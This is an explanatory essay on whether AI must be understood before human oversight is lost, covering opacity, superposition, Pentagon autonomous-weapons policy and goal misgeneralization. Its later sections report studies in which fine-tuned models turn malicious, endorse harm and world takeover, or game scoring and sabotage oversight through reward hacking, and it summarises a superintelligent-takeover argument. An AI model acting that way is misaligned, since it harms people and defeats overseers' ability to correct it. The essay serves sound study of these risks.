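# Whether AI must be made understandable before human oversight of it is lost

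## The argument and the terms it uses

Most current AI systems, from chatbots to the software that steers driverless cars, are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The companies that build them can describe the training in detail but may be unable to explain why a finished system gave one answer rather than another. This is called inscrutability, or opacity. Governments, firms and private users hand decisions to such systems and expect people to oversee them. Some writers doubt that this can work. They argue that people can oversee only what they understand, and that they must gain that understanding before they lose the power to step in.

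Mark Bailey (2023) gives a compact version of the argument in *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*. Bailey chaired cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, first published the essay as *Why humans can't trust AI*, and Scientific American reprinted it on 3 October 2023.

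Bailey starts with trust, which he thinks depends partly on predictability (people act as we foresee) and partly on norms (they act as they should). He finds neither in AI. In his example, a small child runs in front of a self-driving car carrying a passenger, and the software must either hit the child or swerve and crash, perhaps injuring the passenger. A human driver would also find the choice hard but could explain it afterwards, which Bailey thinks supports trust. Nobody can get a comparable explanation by inspecting the car's software. The software might also select hitting the child as the optimal course, something most drivers would instinctively avoid. Bailey adds that AI does not adjust its behaviour to how others perceive it, but later experiments contradict this.

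The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it looks. Bailey himself calls the driver's account a rationalization, and the reasons a person gives afterwards may not be the ones that caused the action. *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023), a blog reply, repeats Bailey's opening with "humans" in place of "AI", and the line about impenetrable inner workings still holds fairly well. Bailey distinguishes the two cases by arguing that people can predict one another because they share the human experience, whereas AI is "alien". But if shared experience lets people trust each other without knowing anything about neurons, then knowledge of inner workings is one source of predictability among several, and a long record of tested behaviour might be another.

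What matters most for policy comes near the end of the essay. Bailey regards human involvement in AI decisions as a good first step that may not last. Companies and governments will nest AI systems inside one another, decisions will come too fast for people to interrupt, and at some critical point human intervention will become impossible. After that people will have no choice except to trust. So explainability and alignment need solving beforehand, all the more because AI is moving into electric grids, the internet and military systems. Put as premises, and with oversight in the place of trust, the argument runs:

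1. AI systems are inscrutable: the people who need to know their reasons for acting cannot work those reasons out.
2. Oversight requires understanding.
3. The chance to intervene is closing.
4. Its loss cannot be undone.

Therefore understanding must come first.

Bailey did not set the argument out like this, and premises 2 and 4 are blunter than anything in his text, but the conclusion depends on both. If people could regain a lost power to intervene, understanding could come late and still be useful. Inscrutability would be only a nuisance if people could oversee systems they do not understand. Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that anyone can reach the necessary understanding in time. If nobody can, the premises support slower deployment, or measures that keep intervention possible for longer, at least as well as they support research into explanations.

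### Neural networks, parameters and training

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic in layers. Each unit, or "neuron", takes in some numbers x, multiplies each by a weight w, adds up the results along with a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and the output a is an activation. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, a constant of 0.1, and a function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.45 − 0.2 + 0.1, an activation of 0.35. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −0.7, so the activation is 0. The activation changed with the inputs even though the parameters stayed the same. In a driving network, the first inputs might be the brightness of camera pixels. Each layer's activations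 feed the next layer, and the last layer outputs steering and braking commands.

Training is the process that sets the parameters. It typically starts from random values. The training program runs examples through the network and scores the errors with a single number, the loss L. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each parameter a little that way:

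w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this a vast number of times, and no engineer picks the value of a particular weight or decides what a particular unit will respond to. A speaker on the podcast *AI, reliability and trust* similarly says that people put the structure in place, the network learns how to use it, and looking at its 175 billion connections gives no insight. Bailey also attributes this opacity to size, and notes that many of the most powerful systems have trillions of parameters.

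An engineer who has the network's files can read every parameter and record every activation, but lacks a translation of those numbers into reasons for the network's behavior. Interpretability is research aimed at producing that translation.

### Explainability, alignment and the steps of oversight

Bailey wants two problems solved, either of which can be solved without the other. Explainability is the ability to give people a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what the people responsible for it intend. Suppose engineers traced the car's choice from camera to steering wheel and found that training had produced a rule of protecting the passenger however much this harms people outside. They would have explained the car, but it would still be misaligned. A different car might brake for children in every situation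 it ever meets, even though nobody could tell how it recognises them. Both cars have the same specified purpose, which is to carry passengers without hurting anyone, but they differ in their learned aim, which is what training has made them pursue. An explanation can expose a bad learned aim, but repairing it takes separate work.

Oversight has four steps: seeing what a system does, judging it, stopping or correcting it, and holding someone answerable. Official definitions tend to cover only some of these steps. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in defence and intelligence, defines "controllability" as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" when needed. This covers seeing and correcting, and the memorandum deals with answerability elsewhere by making commanders and agency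 heads accountable for lawful use. The definition does not mention judging, but taking corrective action "as needed" requires a person who can tell when it is needed.

The steps do not all require the same knowledge. Anyone on the pavement can see the car heading for the child, and a passenger with a brake pedal can stop it, without understanding the network. Judging is harder because a swerve that looks reckless may have avoided a cyclist the passenger never noticed, so whoever judges it would want to know what the software had detected. Answerability falls in between. A court can make a manufacturer pay without finding out why the car swerved, but a manufacturer that does not know why will struggle to show that it has fixed the fault. The premise that oversight requires understanding is therefore much more plausible for judging than for stopping, and treating oversight as one thing obscures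 this difference.

### What would count as resolving the problem

Bailey writes that people should "resolve the explainability and alignment issues" before the critical point. He does not specify what would count as resolving them, and he could mean any of at least three standards.

The most demanding is a full explanation of the system. For the car, engineers would need an account of how its network turns any camera image into a steering command, accurate enough to predict what the car will do in untested scenes. They could then work out in advance what happens when the child runs out, and why.

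A weaker standard is reliable detection of dangerous traits. Engineers may leave most of the network unexplained if they have a method that catches the faults they fear most, such as failing to recognize small children as people or treating a dented bumper as worse than an injured pedestrian. Reliability is hard to establish, because they would need to know how often the method misses a fault that is present and whether it also works on faults that nobody thought to plant in a test car.

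The third standard is having enough evidence for the decision at hand. A city deciding whether to allow the car on its streets in daylight, below 30 miles an hour, could look at crash rates over a long test, how the car responds to dummies that dart out from behind parked vans, and the maker's record of fixing faults. It could then approve that use but not motorway driving at night. This evidence would not explain why the car made any particular choice.

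People who write about trust in AI mix these standards. The University of Michigan working paper *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes an imaginary new consumer product whose workings no one really knows, and remarks that people would be unlikely to trust it if it were a food or a drink. That sounds like a demand for explanation, but the product also has defects that a regulator could fix without learning how it works: its users do not know when they are using it or who profits from it, and no one is accountable for it. Caltech's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?* uses food for the opposite purpose. It says that trusting a technology takes evidence that it is accurate and works in all kinds of conditions, and the computer scientist Yisong Yue points to food as an area where society already has ways of ensuring trustworthiness. Most people who eat yoghurt rely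 on those safeguards without being able to explain fermentation.

The force of the argument depends on what "resolved" means. If it means full explanation, Bailey's car would have to stay off the road until the research is finished. If it means enough evidence for the decision at hand, the conclusion is close to ordinary safety engineering, and few people would dispute it. It would be a mistake to defend the weaker standard and then draw a conclusion that only the stricter one supports.

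### The Pentagon's rule on human involvement

Bailey's one real-world example of oversight is the US Department of Defense, which he says requires a human either "in the loop" or "on the loop" for all AI decision-making. "In the loop" means that the system recommends an action and a person must initiate it. "On the loop" means that the system can act on its own while a person monitors it and can interrupt or alter what it does.

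The text of the department's policy does not support his claim. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023, about eight months before the essay appeared. It covers only weapon systems, not autonomous cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, so it places no requirement on software that sifts intelligence reports or schedules supplies. It does not use the phrases "in the loop" or "on the loop", but it requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

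That standard allows weapons with no person in or on the loop. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, relates the directive's classes to the popular terms. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are "in the loop". Operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which a person can halt, are "on the loop". Autonomous weapons without that supervision are "out of the loop", and US policy does not prohibit them. According to the briefing, human judgment over force means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on what the military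 intends it to do, so the boundary between classes is not sharp. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

The Department of Defense relies largely on review rather than on a human at the controls. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other materiel, when a human supervisor has the least time to think.

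Bailey's requirement does not come from an older, stricter rule either. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) has the same sentence about appropriate levels of human judgment, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, stressed in its annotated copy of the revised directive that the wording had not changed. The Arms Control Association complained that the revision still did not clarify the phrase. The closest match to Bailey's universal requirement is a principle the department adopted in 2020 for its AI in general, which says it must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour but does not require anyone to monitor them.

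The error weakens Bailey's example but somewhat strengthens his argument, because the safeguard he thought might not last was weaker than he supposed. The directive is also relevant to what "understanding" has to mean. The Department of Defense wants weapons technology to be "explainable by relevant personnel", and wants operators to understand a system's functioning, capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions. It backs this with testing against adversaries who adapt, and with proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly when it goes wrong. These steps mostly give a military enough evidence to decide whether to field a weapon, and the directive does not require anyone to explain a network in full.

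Officials still describe their practice in Bailey's terms. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same report describes an April revision of US targeting doctrine, which covers future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from in the loop to on the loop, and according to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may even require completely autonomous systems. The directive is also being revised. In the June memorandum, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary to ask how the department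 would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force (Gallego, 2026).

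## Why a network's internal logic and learned aims are hard to know

Bailey's first premise conflates two kinds of ignorance. Engineers may not know a network's internal logic, which is how it gets from input to output, and they may not know its learned aim. When the self-driving car swerves, an investigator might ask what the software had detected and how that led to the steering command. The investigator might also ask whether the car tends to protect children, protect its passenger, or keep the ride smooth. The obstacles to answering these two kinds of question differ, and so do the remedies.

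### Training does not reward legibility

Training lowers a loss that depends only on a network's outputs. Suppose two driving networks steer identically, but one has a single unit that responds to pedestrians while the other spreads the same information over thousands of units. Both have the same loss, so the basic procedure doesn't favour the readable one. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers can change the training to push a network towards simpler internals, and the survey covers several ways to do this. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce illegible networks, though this may not be true of all training.

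Researchers can interpret some neurons, such as those in image networks that respond to curves. Such clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models, the networks behind chatbots, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The paper explains this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Others had suggested the idea before, but the paper gave the first clear demonstration, in very small networks trained on artificial data.

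### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that corresponds to a concept. In a layer with two neurons, the activations are a point on a plane and a direction is an angle. Two features can lie at 0 and 90 degrees, with one neuron each, without overlapping. A third must overlap with the others, and the total overlap is smallest when the three are evenly spaced at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Elhage and colleagues saw this arrangement in their trained networks, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to explain what a network gains and loses from it.

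Say the features are "child", "cyclist" and "traffic cone". Their directions, with the first neuron's activation given first, are:

child = (1, 0)
cyclist = (−0.5, 0.87)
cone = (−0.5, −0.87)

These neurons can output negative numbers. The first neuron outputs −0.5 for both a cyclist and a cone, so an engineer who watches only that neuron cannot tell them apart. The second neuron distinguishes them, but it outputs 0 for both a child and an empty road.

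Reading both neurons together works better. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in a feature's direction, then adding the results, gives a reading for that feature. A child alone gives readings of 1 for child, −0.5 for cyclist and −0.5 for cone. The two negative readings are interference, and the next layer can remove them with a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This recovers the feature exactly as long as only one is active.

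When two features are active, their directions add. A child and a cyclist together give (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The function deletes the −1 and leaves the correct two features, each at half strength.

| In view | First neuron | Second neuron | Readings for child, cyclist, cone | After deleting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
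| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cone | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Child and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Child and cone | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Cyclist and cone | −1 | 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first neuron is now even less informative. A value of 0.5 could mean a child and a cyclist, a child and a cone, or only a child, detected faintly. Unequal strengths cause a worse error. If the child is present at strength 1 and a distant cyclist at 0.4, the cyclist's reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the network deletes the cyclist. If all three are present at equal strength, the activations cancel to (0, 0). An empty road gives the same values, so no method of reading these two neurons can distinguish the two cases.

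Training can settle on a scheme that makes such mistakes because most concepts are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with one neuron and two features that each occur independently with probability p. If the neuron outputs +1 for one feature and −1 for the other, it fails only when both occur, which happens with probability p². The expected squared error over both features is then 2p². If the neuron instead represents one feature and ignores the other, the expected error is p. For features that occur once in a hundred inputs, sharing the neuron reduces the error fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.0002, and sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important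 and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The one-neuron case also shows how a linear probe can mislead researchers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, and interpretability researchers often use one to test whether a network represents some property. In this case, a weighted sum can recover at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers almost all of it. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the feature.

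A two-neuron example exaggerates how crowded features are in a wide layer. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives an exponential capacity both for storing features and for reading them back linearly. The derivation assumes that features are directions, which needs separate evidence from real networks.

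### Whether large models work this way

Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. The later evidence is favourable but mostly indirect. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of openly available language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in layers at most a few thousand numbers wide, so the tokens' directions must overlap. If the directions spread out about as evenly as geometry allows, their average squared overlap should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width of the layer, and Liu and colleagues found roughly that. But they counted each token as one feature and measured only the final set of weights, which turns activations into tokens. This leaves the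 intermediate layers unmeasured, as Shi and colleagues point out. Concepts such as "pedestrian" or "deception" are presumably represented in those layers.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) makes the stronger claim that studies with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of candidate features, are direct evidence of superposition in trained models, because these studies find more directions than the layer has dimensions. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, which seems right. A method that allows more directions than dimensions will produce many candidates, but this does not establish that they are the features the model uses.

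Neurons can also become polysemantic without crowding. If two features at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Rotating them back restores one feature per neuron. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from crowding and how much from other causes such as rotation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also questions the premise that features are directions, calling it "almost certainly false" that all features in such models are clean linear directions, but it accepts that many are approximately linear over a useful range. Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

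This dispute matters to an overseer mainly because the two accounts call for different remedies. On either account, labeling each neuron with a meaning will not work well. If rotation were the whole problem, the right change of coordinates would recover every feature. But if crowding is a large part of it, recovery depends on assumptions about how many features are active at once, and a few combinations may be impossible to recover, as with the child, the cyclist and the cone.

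### Opaque to whom, and why

All this concerns engineers with full access to a system. Many people who have to answer for a system's decisions have far less access, and philosophers and legal scholars have tried to explain how the two situations differ.

Paul Humphreys (2009), a philosopher of science, introduced the most widely used definition of epistemic opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know, at that time, every element of the process that matters to the knowledge it produces. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adapts this to organisations, defining opacity as the inability of the decision-maker or responsible agent to follow, in time, the steps from a known input to a known useful output. This version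 adds a deadline, so a reconstruction that takes engineers six months might satisfy an accident inquiry but would come too late for a passenger with a hand on the brake.

Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schliesser's post, remarks that much of the opacity in relying on language models resembles the opacity in relying on human experts. Schliesser agrees, and adds that governments have built bureaucracies to manage this kind of ignorance. He worries that a language model's failures will be hard to investigate. Air crash investigators can use flight recorders and wreckage to work back to a cause, but he sees no equivalent for language models. People may establish that a model's output contributed to a disaster without learning which instructions or internal states produced it, so they learn less from each error. He does not rule out that better tools will change this.

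Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity in algorithms. A company or state may keep the algorithm secret, or the people affected may lack the skill to read code. The third cause is the method itself, because machine learning at useful scale produces decision procedures that do not match human styles of reasoning. In the case of the car, a court order can deal with secrecy and an expert witness with lack of skill, but neither helps much if the manufacturer's own engineers cannot interpret the parameters. Bailey's premise depends on this third cause, and the packing of features described above is one way it arises.

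Public debate often confuses the causes of opacity. In *AI and the end of reason*, Papazoglou wants regulators to insist on explainable systems, because people cannot contest a refused loan or a prison sentence when nobody can give the reason for it. He also denies that opacity is intrinsic to AI. He is plainly right when the cause is secrecy. But if a network is opaque because of the method used to build it, an order to explain it may produce nothing usable, though the order could push developers towards designs that people can understand.

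Even a fully readable system can leave people puzzled. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules are too complex for people to understand, from unintuitive ones, whose rules people can state but cannot see a reason for. Suppose engineers discover that a self-driving car slows by 10% on streets where many parked vehicles have roof boxes. The rule might be a good one, if roof boxes are a sign of families whose children may run into the road, or it might be an accident of the training data. To find out which, the engineers need traffic data and a record of what the developers chose to train on and why. More interpretability research will not settle the question. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model as well as how it works.

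### Why a specified purpose does not fix a learned aim

Designers usually know what they want a system to do, and they turn this into a score that training improves. Let R be the reward they intend and R′ some other reward. If R and R′ agree in every situation that occurs in training, a system pursuing R′ scores just as well as one pursuing R. Which one the system learns to pursue then depends on which is easier to learn under the training procedure. R and R′ may disagree only after release, in a situation that training did not include.

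Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

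Throughout training, moving right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, and moving right is apparently easier to learn. The reward itself was correct, since it was given only for coins. The experiment thus shows a system learning the wrong aim, as distinct from the more familiar problem of a badly written target.

"Move right" was itself a guess about the agent's aim, since it might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent carried on through. The training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The parts that chose actions and predicted rewards had therefore learned different substitutes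 for the coin, and an engineer who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the agent was going to do.

Success rates can hide this kind of failure because a coin often lies on the way to the right-hand wall. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. A baseline agent picked up the randomly placed coin 55.50% of the time, and the standard agent beat it by only 3.63%, which may just reflect better survival skills. Someone who saw only the standard agent's score of about 59% might conclude that it was trying to get the coin but wasn't very good at it.

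When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a related maze experiment, though, the agent relied on location until the goal's position had varied over quite a large area. The researchers in the coin experiments also knew to vary the coin's position because they had deliberately made it misleading. The designers of a driving system would have to think of every regularity in their data that the system could learn in place of "do not hurt people", such as children appearing mostly near crossings.

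Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether a system has a wrong aim or is simply incompetent. It compares two explanations of the system's path τ through a new situation. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other as the output of a fixed procedure with no goal. The first gives the path the probability

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where the sum runs over possible rewards and η(R) is how plausible each was beforehand. If this exceeds the corresponding probability for goalless procedures, and the system still earns little of the intended reward, the diagnosis is goal misgeneralization. On a small grid, the method gave a path to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, against 0.07 for a path that had merely got stuck. The authors concede that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and that choosing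 η is hard. So there is a workable definition of a learned aim, but for a large model nobody can compute it.

### Emergent misalignment

CoinRun is a toy, and its agent could only run and jump. A stranger result came from chatbots. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, answered with code that had security flaws the answers never mentioned. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its replies were malicious, including support for harming people and for taking over the world.

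*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate educational reason. So neither further training nor insecure code seems to be enough on its own. The training that did cause the change differed in implying that an assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

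The rate of malicious replies depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the familiar rate of 20% comes from eight questions that the original team chose after seeing which answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. That is still striking for a model fine-tuned only on bad code, but much less alarming than 20%.

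In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also produced the effect in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, through reinforcement learning in which the only signal was a score that rewarded wrong answers. Because a single score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, they take this to suggest that training draws on something already present in the model. The written reasoning of o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a finding consistent with this, that a model learns to adopt a broadly bad character more easily than to behave badly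 only in code. The model learns to be malicious much as the CoinRun agent learned to move right.

Other models are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which have 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed clear misalignment in both runs. Three more showed it in one run. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), which is a concern if models keep growing. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment fell in all four models tested. This does not contradict the pattern, because the two open models were also large, with 235 billion and 397 billion parameters.

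Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appears late, usually after the models have mastered the coding task. Stopping training early avoided it in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable artefact of overtraining, which may be too optimistic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in its review of remedies, notes that early stopping only suppressed the behaviour in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's own models. It also cites a study in which three standard remedies reduced the misalignment, but some still appeared in response to triggers, including entirely benign prompts.

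Another objection to these experiments, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* attributes to Minder and colleagues, is that companies don't build their products by training only on narrow, bad data. Wang and colleagues' results partly support this objection. When they used natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But reward hacking on real coding tasks, where a model games the scoring instead of doing the work, increased deception and sabotage of oversight even without broad misalignment.

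The other doubt is whether "aim" is the right word. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), which covers a model trained on insecure code, among others, reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers sample their answers repeatedly. A model that recommends murder in one sample and friendship in the next has departed from its specified purpose, but it may not have acquired another. It might be more accurate to say that training changed which character the model plays, and how often. This makes oversight harder, because a few questions are less likely to reveal an unstable disposition than a fixed one.

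### Models with no single purpose

The CoinRun researchers could see that something was wrong because everybody knew what the agent was for. There is no such check for a general-purpose language model. Developers train it to predict text and then adjust it towards helpful and harmless answers. People then use it to draft contracts, fix code or talk through a divorce. An operations researcher commenting on Schliesser's post contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where engineers train a model to answer one question well by one measure. Language models, he says, "[are] not being trained to solve the problems that we're asking of them". Developers regard this as the attraction, and Wang and colleagues write that part of these models' promise is solving problems their creators did not anticipate.

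Even if Joshua Kroll is right that knowing a system's purpose makes it understandable, it is unclear which purpose applies to an AI model. The developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the user may all want different things. For example, refusing to write exploit code can be correct when the model is deployed in a school but a malfunction when a security firm uses it.

Researchers work around the lack of a specification by listing things that no model should do, but their lists differ. Wang and colleagues count a reply as misaligned if it shows intent to harm or control people or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but they exclude a mere wish for more power. Schreiber and Goldstein use 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including "power seeking and control". One of the sentences begins with a betrayal of trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 continued it with "end the friendship"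 after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Those two completions are easy to judge without a specification, but many cases are less clear. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI models grade the same 100 completions, the graders agreed only moderately. A general model's aims are therefore hard to know partly because there is no agreed standard for judging them, and even full access to its parameters would not solve that problem.

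### Which is worse for oversight

Two words are enough to predict what the CoinRun agent will do, which is the kind of understanding that matters most to a bystander, but the agent learned the wrong goal. Being able to predict a system does little to reassure the people it endangers. Anyone crossing the road would prefer a car that always brakes for children, even if its decisions can't be traced, to a fully explained car that puts its passenger first. Langosco and colleagues argue that wrong goals are especially serious because an incompetent system mostly causes accidents, whereas a capable system with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

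Unlike the pedestrian, an overseer hasn't been told which car is which. An opaque car that protects children and an opaque car that protects them only near crossings look the same in any test that takes place near crossings. If the bad aim is legible, people can object to it, keep the car off the road or retrain it. Retraining may even be easy, as it was with coins in 2% of levels, or with the 200 harmless examples that Wang and colleagues used to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Opacity stops people from finding a bad aim before it does damage, so an opaque bad aim is more dangerous than a legible one as long as someone can still intervene.

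This supports the demand for full explanation less than it might appear to. In both lines of research, people first discovered the bad aim from the outside, by moving a coin or asking an unrelated question. They looked inside the networks later, which helped but didn't explain very much. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad data and found one feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that separated the misaligned models from the others. In some cases it signalled misalignment before the sampled answers showed any. They found it by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so it may not detect other kinds of bad aim. But it was one of 2.1 million candidate features, and they did not need to understand the rest.

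## Whether AI systems are alien minds

The "toxic persona" that OpenAI's researchers found inside GPT-4o is a familiar character to anyone who has spent time on internet forums. Yet Bailey calls AI "alien", because it lacks the shared experience that lets people predict one another. Other writers call AI alien for different reasons. The word covers at least five claims:

- alien origin: the system came from a process unlike evolution, birth and upbringing
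- alien computation: it gets from input to output by steps that people do not use
- alien concepts: it sorts the world into categories for which people have no words
- alien motives: it pursues things that no person would want for their own sake
- alien behaviour: human experience does not help people predict what it will do

A pocket calculator has an alien origin and works in binary, but anyone who can add can predict its output. So a system can be alien in its origin and computation without behaving in an alien way, and Bailey's argument depends on alien behaviour.

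The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in *Nexus* (2024) that "AI" might better stand for "alien intelligence", because it reaches decisions and ideas in ways people do not. This is mainly a claim about computation. One of his examples is a move that AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game. The example supports Harari's claim about computation, but it is weaker evidence that AI behaviour is alien, because everyone in the room knew the program was trying to win at Go, even though experts failed to foresee the move.

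The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises the argument about AI motives in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) roughly as follows. Current methods produce AI systems driven by a tangle of strange impulses that happened to earn reward in training. Such a system would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligent one could take over and create it. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to natural selection, which favoured creatures that left many descendants but produced a species that uses contraception.

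### From a different origin to uncertain values

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), uses "alien" more cautiously in his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September. The word appears only in the title and near the end, so readers have to infer its meaning from the argument in between.

That argument starts with computing power. Pachocki says that OpenAI became convinced around 2017 that using more computing power reliably improved results, and he regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, so AI is "grown more than designed". The resulting system works with abstract concepts and can simulate aspects of human behaviour. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but cannot fully describe how the whole system behaves. OpenAI's large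 training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

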